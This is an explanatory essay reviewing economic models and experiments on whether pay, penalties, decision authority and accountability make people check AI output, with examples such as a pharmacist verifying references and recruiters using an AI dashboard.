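The theorems assume that payments cannot be negative, but some workers can lose a great deal through a mistake. In the simple case, a fine F for each wrong output gives e = pF, so the fines needed to hold e at 0.5 are 5, 50 and 500, the same as the rewards. But the worker pays only when an output is wrong, and the fines average 0.25 per task at all three error rates. The employer can pay the worker 0.375 per task to cover the expected fines and the effort, then collect an average of 0.25 back. Its net cost is 0.125 per task, equal to the worker's cost of effort.

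Penalties can therefore stop average pay from growing as the AI improves, but the penalty for each error must still grow. Few employees could pay a $21,050 fine for one bad reference, and a professional licence doesn't become more valuable when the AI improves. Suppose losing her licence would cost the pharmacist $500,000, and 1% of uncaught errors lead to that. Each uncaught error then costs her $5,000 on average, which justifies a $20 check only while the error rate is above about 0.42%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of losing her licence after an uncaught error would have to be about 4.2% to keep her checking. Regulators can raise that chance by detecting more errors.

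This calculation doesn't account for fear. Someone afraid of losing her livelihood may keep checking well below 0.42%, or may refuse to use the AI at all.

Similarly, De Chiara, Manna and Singh find in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that making companies that operate AI systems liable for harm from hallucinations can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the systems. A penalty too small to change behaviour only shifts the cost of an error from one party to another.

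### Giving people the final decision

An employer can also try to motivate people by letting them make the final decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a worker, such as a hiring manager choosing among applicants, who researches several options while an AI identifies the firm's best option with probability E. If the AI makes the final decision, the manager's research matters only when the AI finds nothing. If the manager makes it, his research also lets him choose someone he prefers to the AI's candidate.

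Under a simple assumption about the burden of effort, the manager's effort is 1 − E when the AI decides and 1 − βE when he decides, where β is how much the AI's choice is worth to him as a share of what his own preferred choice is worth. If E is 0.6 and β is 0.5, his effort is 0.4 when the AI decides and 0.7 when he does. Raising E to 0.8 lowers these figures to 0.2 and 0.6. Athey and colleagues describe the danger as falling "asleep at the wheel", and Fabrizio Dell'Acqua later tested the idea on recruiters.

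Lower effort can outweigh the benefit of better AI. Suppose the manager's favourite candidate is worth 80 to the firm and the firm's favourite is worth 100. Without AI, this manager puts in full effort and the firm gets 80. If an AI with E = 0.375 takes over the final decision, the firm's average payoff falls to about 69, and it rises above 80 only when E passes 0.75. Athey and colleagues find that in such cases a firm may do better with a less reliable AI than the best one it could have built. This is also one of the responses to the contracting paradox.

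Athey and her coauthors even find cases where a firm would prefer an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices the worker dislikes. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives Athey's example of a biased hiring manager who faces an unbiased AI. He may work harder and read every application, but he does it to argue for the people he prefers, which is not the firm's goal.

Authority motivates the manager in this model because he disagrees with the AI about what is best. If he likes the AI's choice as much as his own, β is 1 and he puts in the same effort whoever decides. This limits what the model implies for checking facts. The pharmacist wants correct references, so having the final say may do little by itself to make her open the sources.

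### Asking for less careful work

Firms can also stop asking for careful work. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a worker who always succeeds with high effort and sometimes succeeds with low effort. To get high effort, the firm must pay a wage for success that is at least the extra cost of high effort divided by the chance that low effort fails. If that chance is the AI's error rate, this is the same calculation as for the pharmacist's bonus.

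In their main model, though, AI makes work easier without changing the chance of failure. They assume it lowers the cost of acceptable work (low effort) by more than the cost of excellent work (high effort). Say high effort costs the worker 10, low effort costs 6 and low effort fails 20% of the time. To induce high effort, the firm must pay (10 − 6) ÷ 0.2 = 20 for success. If AI cuts the two costs to 9 and 3, the firm must pay 30, even though the job has become easier.

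If success is worth 40 to the firm and the worker could get 9.5 elsewhere, the firm earns 20 from high effort and 16.5 from low effort before AI. With AI, it earns 10 from high effort and 19.5 from low effort, so it switches to low effort. Its profit falls from 20 to 19.5, and the worker's gain after effort falls from 10 to 9.5. Fahn and colleagues explain that a firm might end up with AI that harms it because staff can use chatbots without telling anyone, and each worker gains from doing so until the firm changes the pay or the job.

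The jobs that disappear in this way involve discretion, checking and responsibility for quality. Fahn and colleagues suggest that the same logic applies when AI writes a first draft and people check and refine it. They expect the change mainly where workers have poor alternatives, because a firm has to pay workers with good alternatives well anyway and can make that pay depend on success at no extra cost.

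The prediction depends on which kind of work AI makes easier. A tool that finds the relevant passage in each cited paper would reduce the effort of careful checking, perhaps by more than it reduces the effort of skimming. If so, the difference in effort between the two would shrink, and careful work would become cheaper to pay for.

### When workers misjudge the AI

Total performance can rise even when workers put less effort into each task. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited capacity among projects. If they judge the AI accurately, they spend less effort on each project as it improves and complete more projects, which raises their total performance.

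When workers think the AI is better than it is, they cut their effort too much, and over some range a more capable AI lowers total performance. Workers who underrate the AI still produce more as it improves, but the gains are slower.

Correcting workers' beliefs about the AI is especially valuable when they overrate it. Unlike accuracy pay, correction doesn't require a larger bonus for each new AI model. But correcting workers who underrate the AI can lower the firm's profit. In the economic model, the firm pays for the AI on every project and would like workers to put more effort into fewer projects, which workers who underrate the AI already do.

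## Experiments that put money on getting it right

If people weigh the effort of checking against what it could save them, paying them more for right answers should lead them to accept fewer wrong ones. Researchers have tested this by giving people an AI that makes known mistakes and paying some of them for accuracy. The money usually changed behaviour as expected. But in the experiments with chatbots, people who were paid for accuracy still did worse when the chatbot was wrong than people who had no chatbot.

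### Mazes worth a cent or fifty cents

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) reported an early test in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people accept wrong AI answers because they weigh effort against benefit, often without noticing, and disputed the idea that this is an unavoidable feature of human thinking. Participants recruited online saw a maze with four possible exits and a simulated AI's suggestion of the correct one. The suggestion was right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot tests.

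In the bonus experiment, 114 people worked on mazes of 50 by 50 squares. Each person earned $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. Nobody learned during this phase whether their answers were right. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. Because the same people worked for both bonuses without feedback, this change is easier to attribute to money than the changes in some later experiments.

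Making the AI's suggestions easier to check had a larger effect than raising the bonus. Half of the participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze, so a wrong suggestion visibly ran through a wall. Using separate statistical models, Vasconcelos and colleagues estimated that the highlighted path reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 2.47 on the models' scale, while the fifty-fold increase in the bonus reduced it by 0.93.

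Their other experiments varied effort without changing the pay. Without a highlighted path, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes but helped in the largest ones, which took the most work to solve alone. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and helped less. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.

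In the rule p × q × L > c, the bonus raises L and the highlighted path lowers c. Both changes had the effects the rule predicts, at least when checking required only a careful look at the screen.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) asked participants seven questions whose quick, obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

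In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, which offered no bonus for accuracy, people who consulted the chatbot overrode only 20.2% of its wrong answers. The researchers call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender", and they tried to reduce it in their third experiment, with 450 people recruited online. One group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether their answer was right. The control group got no bonus and no feedback.

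| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong chatbot answers overridden | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right chatbot answers accepted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy on a question without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only the questions on which people opened the chat. On these questions, people in the bonus group were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. General distrust doesn't explain their increase in overrides, because they also accepted more of the right answers.

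They had also become better at the puzzles. On the one question each person answered without the chatbot, accuracy rose by 22 percentage points, the same as the rise in overrides. Someone who works out that the ball costs 5 cents will reject an answer of 10 cents without being suspicious of the AI. So the bonus and feedback may have made people think harder about the questions in general, and they may have caught the chatbot's errors as a by-product.

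The override rate can't settle this. As Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, a person who submits the AI's wrong answer might have given the same answer alone, so researchers need to know each person's unaided answer before they can blame the AI. The problem is serious here because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves.

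Even so, people in the bonus group got only 45.5% of questions right when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% without the chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was about 50 points higher with a right chatbot than with a wrong one in the control group, and still about 44 points higher in the bonus group.

Shaw and Nave changed the bonus and the feedback together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. People could have learned from the feedback alone that the questions were tricky and the chatbot was unreliable. In the rule, feedback raises a person's estimate of p, while the bonus raises L. Employers can usually offer only the bonus, because they seldom know right away which answers are wrong.

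Their second experiment tested the effect of time, the main component of c. Of 485 people, 228 had 30 seconds for each question and the rest had no limit. The limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it. The rule predicts fewer overrides under time pressure, but people who opened the chat overrode about the same share of its wrong answers, 25.4% without a limit and 27.7% with one. People without a limit already accepted about three quarters of the wrong answers, though, so they may have been making too little effort for a deadline to reduce it much.

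The time limit therefore hurt people's reasoning without making them noticeably more trusting. It also made an accurate chatbot more useful. Regular users with 30 seconds got 71.3% of questions right when the chatbot was right, more than double the score of people working alone for the same time. They got 12.1% right when it was wrong.

### Paying people to admit they don't know

Sometimes a user has no better answer to replace the AI's and would do best to leave the question open. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this choice with six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that rarely appear in online text, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer any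 question. In two experiments without money, access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 36% to 6% and from 44% to 3%.

Three further experiments added financial stakes. Some people gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", while others' pay did not depend on their answers. Study 2 explained the payments once, at the start. Study 3 repeated the explanation with every question, in case people had forgotten it, and dropped the question about how confident they felt, in case that had encouraged guessing. In both studies, people chose whether to ask the AI. Study 4 used the same design as Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically. The table gives each result without stakes and then with them.

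| | Study 2 (812 people) | Study 3 (843 people) | Study 4 (853 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", no AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |
| "I don't know", with AI | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| Right answers, no AI | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |
| Right answers, with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Requests for AI advice, out of six | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | Shown automatically |

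With money at stake, people asked the AI for help somewhat less often and gave more right answers when they had access to it. The advice was the same with and without stakes, so the improvement must have come from how people used it. Accuracy rose in Study 4 too, where everyone saw the AI's answer, which suggests people also became more willing to reject it.

Stakes did much less to make people admit ignorance. In Study 2, they had no significant effect on "I don't know" responses among people with or without the AI. Stakes increased these responses in both groups in Study 3, but in Study 4 the increase was significant only among people with the AI. In all three experiments, people with the AI and money at stake still said "I don't know" far less often than people with neither.

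Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people more willing to decline but that the AI would weaken this effect. The weakening did not appear in any of the three experiments (p = .312, .506 and .784). The AI made people much less willing to decline. Stakes made them slightly more willing, by about the same amount with or without the AI.

Their confidence may explain why the money had so little effect. Under this payment rule, anyone who thinks they are more than 50% likely to be right expects to gain by answering. In Study 2, people with the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If that rating is read as a probability, they expected to gain about 5 cents per answer. Raising the gain and the loss to $10 each would not change whether they answered or declined, although it might lead them to look for better information first. For declining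 to be the better choice at that confidence, the penalty for a wrong answer would have to be nearly three times the reward for a right one.

They were badly mistaken about their chances. Under the payment rule, the average results work out to a loss over the six questions of 36 to 39 cents for people with the AI and 3 to 8 cents for those without it. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing. This is again the problem of misjudging p, and the AI's fluent answers seem to have caused it here.

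Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked elsewhere for the answers, so the experiments measure how far people followed the AI but not how much they checked its answers. The researchers also point out that nobody knows whether "I don't know" would become so rare with an AI that is usually right.

### A bonus for working alone

Paying for correct answers rewards people equally whether they work out the answer or accept the AI's. Holstein and colleagues tried to correct this by paying extra for correct independent work. In their model, the bonus should equal the value of the effort needed to solve the task divided by the user's chance of getting it right. If the effort is valued at $4 and the chance is 90%, the bonus is about $4.44.

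The researchers tested the idea on 180 people recruited online, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each picture, participants saw the AI's answer and one of four confidence levels, then either accepted the answer or classified the picture themselves. The researchers chose some pictures on which people usually did better than the AI, some on which the AI usually did better, and some on which they did about equally well.

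One group of 60 received standard pay. A second received a flat bonus for independent work on any picture, and a third received a larger bonus only when the AI's confidence was low. All three groups could earn at most £1.80.

| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | £0.06 | £0.03 | £0.03 |
| Bonus for a right answer found independently | None | £0.03 | £0.06 when AI confidence was low |
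| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to work alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy on all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced outright acceptance of the AI's answers, but the flat bonus slightly lowered accuracy. Many people in that group clicked to work alone and then entered the AI's answer anyway. Some may have reached the same answer themselves, but others wrote that they chose to work alone just for the money. Counting how often people chose to work alone would therefore have made the flat bonus look much more successful than it was.

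The targeted bonus raised accuracy by 7.4 points on the pictures where people usually beat the AI. It also raised mental load, and people finished fewer pictures. Multiplying average accuracy by average output gives roughly 16.3 correct answers per person with standard pay, 17.0 with the flat bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. The targeted bonus gives better results but takes longer when every picture has to be sorted, and it may not be worth paying when the aim is to sort as many as possible before a deadline.

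The evidence for the accuracy gains is weaker than the published significance tests suggest. Overall accuracy differed between groups by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the gain on pictures where people beat the AI was about a quarter of a standard deviation. An ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 could not tell differences this small from chance. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants with more precise results, and their test statistics are far larger than groups of that size would normally produce. The changes in how often people accepted the AI's answers are much larger and don't depend on the weighting.

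The bonuses also came with a cut in the basic reward from £0.06 to £0.03, which kept the maximum pay equal. This made accepting a correct AI answer less valuable and independent work more valuable, so the results don't show what a bonus would do on top of someone's existing pay.

### From puzzles to documents

All of these sums are small. Participants in Shaw and Nave's bonus group could earn $1.40 plus whatever they won in the lottery, and those in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues could gain or lose at most $0.60. A professional who signs off a document may have a career at stake, and might check far more carefully than someone playing for 20 cents. But the participants knew exactly what each answer was worth. At work, the loss from a missed error is uncertain and may come years later, so a much larger sum could have a weaker effect than these experiments imply.

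The participants were mostly people who do short paid tasks online. Vasconcelos and colleagues accepted only people with an approval rating of at least 95%, who already had a record of satisfying the researchers who paid them. The participants had no training in the subject of the task and no professional reputation in it to protect. Experts might spot errors that these participants missed, or might be so used to a particular tool that a bonus makes little difference.

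Checking a puzzle is also simpler than checking a document. The maze or photograph is on the screen, and a person can check the one answer by doing the task again. The pharmacist has to choose what to check, find each source and read it. Money may motivate her to start, but the maze experiment didn't test whether it would keep her going to the ninth reference. Marcoccia and colleagues came closer to her situation, because their participants couldn't work out the colour of a football shirt by thinking harder. They had to remember it, look it up or admit that they didn't know.

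### When errors are rare

The AI in these experiments made mistakes far more often than current models do on many tasks. It was wrong about a fifth of the time in the mazes, half the time in Shaw and Nave's puzzles and almost always in the film questions. By comparison, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims in real conversations were wrong.

Each check is worth less when errors are rare. If 1% rather than half of the chatbot's answers had been wrong, Shaw and Nave would have had to pay $10 per right answer, ignoring the lottery, to give people the same financial reason to check.

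People also rely on an AI more when they have seen it make fewer mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

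Bids fell less than the failures would seem to justify. If participants had expected the tool to fail as often as it did in the demonstration, and had cared only about average earnings, their bids would have fallen from about $0.45 to $0.25. But they had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected those instructions to cause further failures. The experiment measured willingness to use an AI, and participants did not have to find its errors. Still, the result is a reason to expect people to rely more on a model that is wrong once in a hundred times than on one that is wrong half the time.

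Research on visual search provides more direct evidence about detection. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target object in a series of images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Later studies have found the same pattern in baggage screening and mammography, including among medical professionals at work.

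Kunar and colleagues cite two explanations. People who rarely find a target stop searching sooner, and they need stronger evidence before reporting one. Their ability to tell a target from its surroundings does not seem to change. If the same happens with AI output, a person who catches most errors in an experiment could miss many more at work without becoming any less skilled. The figures themselves may not carry over, however, because looking for objects in pictures differs from checking references.

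The evidence on whether pay overcomes this effect is mixed. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, cite one experiment in which higher rewards restored people's detection of rare targets and two others with contradictory findings. In their own experiments, each with 36 people, participants looked for three kinds of target under a time limit and earned points towards a £25 lottery. Giving more points for the rarer targets made people find them faster and miss fewer of them than giving the same points for all three. But rarity still affected performance more than reward did.

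Motivation can also lead people to report more errors without making them better at recognising errors. In one of Kunar and colleagues' experiments, people without medical training searched mammograms, 4% of which showed a cancer. The researchers falsely told some participants that they were missing around 40% of the cancers when most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but they raised more false alarms and did not get measurably better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. When the false feedback covered both kinds of mistake, false alarms rose and misses did not fall. Emphasising the medical importance of the task reduced misses. Signing a pledge to do one's best helped in a search for letters but not in the mammogram search.

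False alarms matter more when errors are rare. The person described earlier catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags about 4% of correct statements. If 10% of statements are wrong, two thirds of that person's flags are right. If 2% are wrong, only about a quarter are, and checking the false alarms takes time. Software has the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that look for fabricated references, found that when 2% of references were fabricated, only about 16% of the best independent tool's flags were genuine. A bonus that makes people more suspicious could therefore look useful in an experiment where half of the answers are wrong, but not be worthwhile at work if errors there are rare.

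Making errors more frequent has worked better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was adding short runs of images with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms.

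Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested something closer to the planted errors that employers might use. They scattered images with known targets through the task and told people after each one whether they had been right. People then missed fewer of the other rare targets, but when there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often it had appeared among the planted ones. Eye tracking showed that people's attention went more readily to things that resembled the planted targets, and that they did not examine more of each image. These results support the concern about planting only one kind of error.

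## Experiments that make people answer for their decisions

People in the bonus experiments knew how much they would earn for each right answer, but didn't have to explain how they reached it. Many professionals are in the opposite situation. A hospital pharmacist earns no bonus for each correct reference, but a committee may ask her where she found a dose. In the 1990s, psychologists began testing whether having to explain their decisions makes people check a machine's output, using simulated cockpits and automated aids much simpler than language models.

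### Missed events in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, a report Skitka wrote for NASA, describes an experiment that measured the problem before anyone tried to fix it. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. About half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map never did.

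Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (omission errors), while students without it missed only 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (commission errors), even though they could have caught each one by checking the gauges or map. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without the aid.

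Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds (the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors). Skitka asked about this only after the flights, so the answers may reflect how students had behaved rather than what caused their behavior. Too much faith in the aid doesn't explain the errors well, because students on average thought its instructions were right only about 82% of the time. In the rule p × q × L > c, they overestimated p, the chance that the aid was wrong, which should have made them check more.

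In another of Skitka's experiments, 70 students read about a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other. She told them how reliable each source was, and they mostly followed the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. She concluded that people in the simulated flights had followed wrong instructions because they never looked at the gauges. If so, most commission errors happened because people didn't check, and deciding whether to check is the step that motivation affects most.

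### Answering for speed or for accuracy

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability would make students check an automated aid during simulated flights. They made some students accountable for speed, some for accuracy and some for overall performance, and compared them with students who were not accountable for anything. Students accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. Lower error rates were associated with more checking of the aid against the other instruments, and the extra checking didn't measurably slow the students' responses.

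It therefore mattered what people had to answer for. An employer who counts finished documents per hour makes staff accountable for speed, which gives them no reason to look for errors. Checking was also unusually quick in the experiment because the gauges were on the same screen. The pharmacist would need several minutes to check each source, so the same accountability might change her behaviour less.

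Few researchers followed this up. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found only one other published study of accountability among people working with automation. That study, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat search with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. According to Wilkins, accountability reduced omission and commission errors there too.

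Wilkins's own experiment had no researcher in the room. He told half of his 40 participants that he would interview them after they played a computer game with an automated partner, and told the rest that he was collecting no data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: the two players' scores and the number of resources shared. They did not differ significantly in how ready they felt to justify their decisions. The experiment didn't measure whether people noticed the partner's mistakes, so it provides little evidence about error detection.

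### Pilots who already felt accountable

Mosier and colleagues ran a companion experiment with experienced airline pilots. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* says the student and pilot studies ran concurrently to test how accountability affects automation bias. The researchers told one group that they would monitor and evaluate how the pilots used the automated systems, and would interview them afterwards about their performance and strategies. They told the other group that the recording computer had broken down. To make this convincing, they switched off the monitors and pointed the camera away.

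The imposed accountability had no significant effect. After the flights, the pilots reported in a questionnaire how accountable they felt for their performance and their use of the automation. But those who reported feeling more accountable had double-checked the automation more often and made fewer omission errors.

That second finding is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. Checking could also lead pilots to report feeling accountable, since those who have just double-checked everything have good reason to describe themselves as taking responsibility. The researchers found the link in an analysis they ran after the experiment, which makes a chance result more likely than in a planned test.

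The interview may have had no effect because airline pilots already answer to employers, regulators and passengers. If so, accountability might do more for people who have little of it, such as students in a laboratory or an employee writing a note that nobody will read. The experiment can't establish this. Among these pilots, those with more experience tended to show more automation bias.

### A second person and an instruction to check

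Skitka also tested whether a second person would help. She compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs, in which both students were responsible for monitoring but only the pilot pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which simulated a real co-pilot's other duties. Pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as people working alone.

This result is less discouraging than the earlier calculation in which two reviewers caught fewer errors than one, but it doesn't suggest that two will catch more. The co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, which may have affected the result, though a second reviewer in an organisation usually has other work too. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

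The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and a second group that they must. She explained omission and commission errors to a third group and told them how to avoid both, including by checking every instruction. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others, and none of the training reduced omission errors.

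For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction from the aid, but it made no difference. The prompt had little chance of preventing omission errors, because those happen when the aid sends no message for it to appear beside. It could have prevented commission errors, but nobody was going to ask the students whether they had obeyed it, or whether they had followed the training that told them they must check.

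### Judging the work or the result

The effect of accountability seems to depend on what people expect to have to justify. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, whose hiring experiment appears below, cite research in which holding people accountable for how they made a decision (process accountability) improved their performance, while holding them accountable for the result (outcome accountability) did not.

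The psychological explanation is that people prepare for the questions they expect. Someone who may have to defend any step looks for weak points in each one beforehand, while someone judged on the result doesn't learn which step to improve and may just worry more. Wilkins cites a review by the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock (1999), which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know the audience. People who learn of it after deciding find it easiest to defend what they have already done. People who can't guess what the audience wants to hear have to prepare for any objection.

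Process accountability also has a practical advantage when errors are rare. If each of the pharmacist's twelve references has a 1% chance of being wrong, all twelve are right about 89% of the time. So even if she opened none of the sources, a committee that judged only her draft would usually find nothing wrong, while one that asked for her notes on each source would immediately see that she hadn't checked them.

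But process accountability rewards the steps the audience can see, and the pharmacist could open twelve papers without reading them. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's dissertation on accountability, leaves open which form leads to more accurate judgements. Process accountability probably suits checking references, because everyone knows what a proper check involves. When nobody is sure of the best method, judging people on results at least leaves them free to look for a better one.

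### Hiring with an AI dashboard

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, examined the question with AI. They asked 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, to act as recruiters and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it had failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

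One group got basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential. A third read that European data protection law required them to check the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
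| Felt responsible (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Good choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Good choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

People in the responsibility group felt more responsible, but they didn't check significantly more or choose better applicants. The warning led to more checking on some measures, but not to better choices. It also raised people's opinion of their own decisions, from 3.72 to 4.26 out of 5. This added confidence without better choices could do harm if it leads people to stop checking sooner next time.

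Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the third group may have felt responsible for the outcome rather than the process. This fits the earlier research but doesn't quite fit the study's instructions, which told people to expect questions about their reasoning. They also suggest that the comparison group may have felt accountable too, because participants in any experiment expect the researchers to evaluate them.

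The design also made an effect hard to find. People who checked more chose better, but every group averaged more than four good choices out of five, which left little room for improvement. Comparing two groups of about 30 people can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more, and the responsibility group's two extra pages on the first job were a difference of only about 0.2. The results make a large effect of this kind of instruction unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

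### Justifying the use of a language model

Few known experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary whether users of a language model must answer for its errors, sign its output or accept liability for it. The closest is *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), which required people to justify their decisions but did not make them accountable to anyone.

In a university data science course, 129 students wrote short research proposals and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four of the suggestions were sound, and the researchers had instructed the model to make the other four flawed. One offered an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed a structure unsuited to the document. Half of the students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other half also wrote a brief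 reason for each decision.

Writing reasons for their decisions raised the rate at which students overrode flawed suggestions from 35% to 59%. Their acceptance of sound suggestions went from 81% to 86%, which was not a statistically significant change, so general distrust doesn't explain the increase in overrides. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about two minutes to about five, including time spent typing.

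The students often gave weak reasons for their decisions. One accepted the fabricated theory because "extra evidence always nice". Most of those who rejected the misinterpreted results had spotted the faulty logic, but many who rejected the irrelevant data or the unsuitable structure just called the change unnecessary. Some students gave the same short reason for every flawed suggestion. The 59% override rate for flawed suggestions therefore overstates how many flaws the students recognised.

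The students answered anonymously, so no teacher could reward or punish them for the reasons they gave. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, people expected questions but wrote nothing while they worked. The results hint that writing a reason for each decision helps more than expecting to discuss it later, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this. For example, half of the writing suggestions were flawed, and the students knew the subject because the proposals were their own. A better test would use a single task and vary both whether people write down their reasons and whether they expect to answer to someone.

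*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026), a registered experiment due to run until December 2027, should provide some evidence on responsibility. Participants forecast demand for products, some with the help of an AI forecasting tool. The researchers tell some of them that they are responsible for the tool's errors and others that a separate analytics team is. A second experiment will separate the effects of liability for errors, monitoring of the user's performance, and the user's right to challenge the AI. Each experiment is planned for about 400 people.

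The main measure is how far people move towards the AI's forecast. Someone who first predicts sales of 100, sees an AI forecast of 140 and settles on 130 has moved three quarters of the way, a score of 0.75. A lower score could mean that people check more carefully or that they distrust the AI whether it is right or wrong, so Dharanikota and Ilango will also measure the accuracy of the final forecasts.

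### When the AI is the easier excuse

Having to justify a decision can also make people more likely to accept the AI's advice, if citing that advice is the easiest justification. Wilkins describes an experiment by Tetlock in which people expected to defend their views to someone who held a different position. Some thought in a more complex way, but others simply shifted their views. If the pharmacist's committee chose the AI system and trusts it, she already knows that agreeing with the AI will please them.

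Suppose a user is choosing between two possible answers and favours the one that the AI rejects. She expects 10 units of blame if she overrides the AI and is wrong, but only 4 if she follows it and it is wrong, because she can point out that she used the approved system. To minimise her expected blame, she should follow the AI unless she is more than 71% sure that it is wrong (10 ÷ 14). Multiplying the blame for both mistakes by ten would not change that threshold. Stronger accountability would give her more reason to find out which answer is right, but if she couldn't, she would still follow the AI when she thought it was probably wrong but was less than 71% sure.

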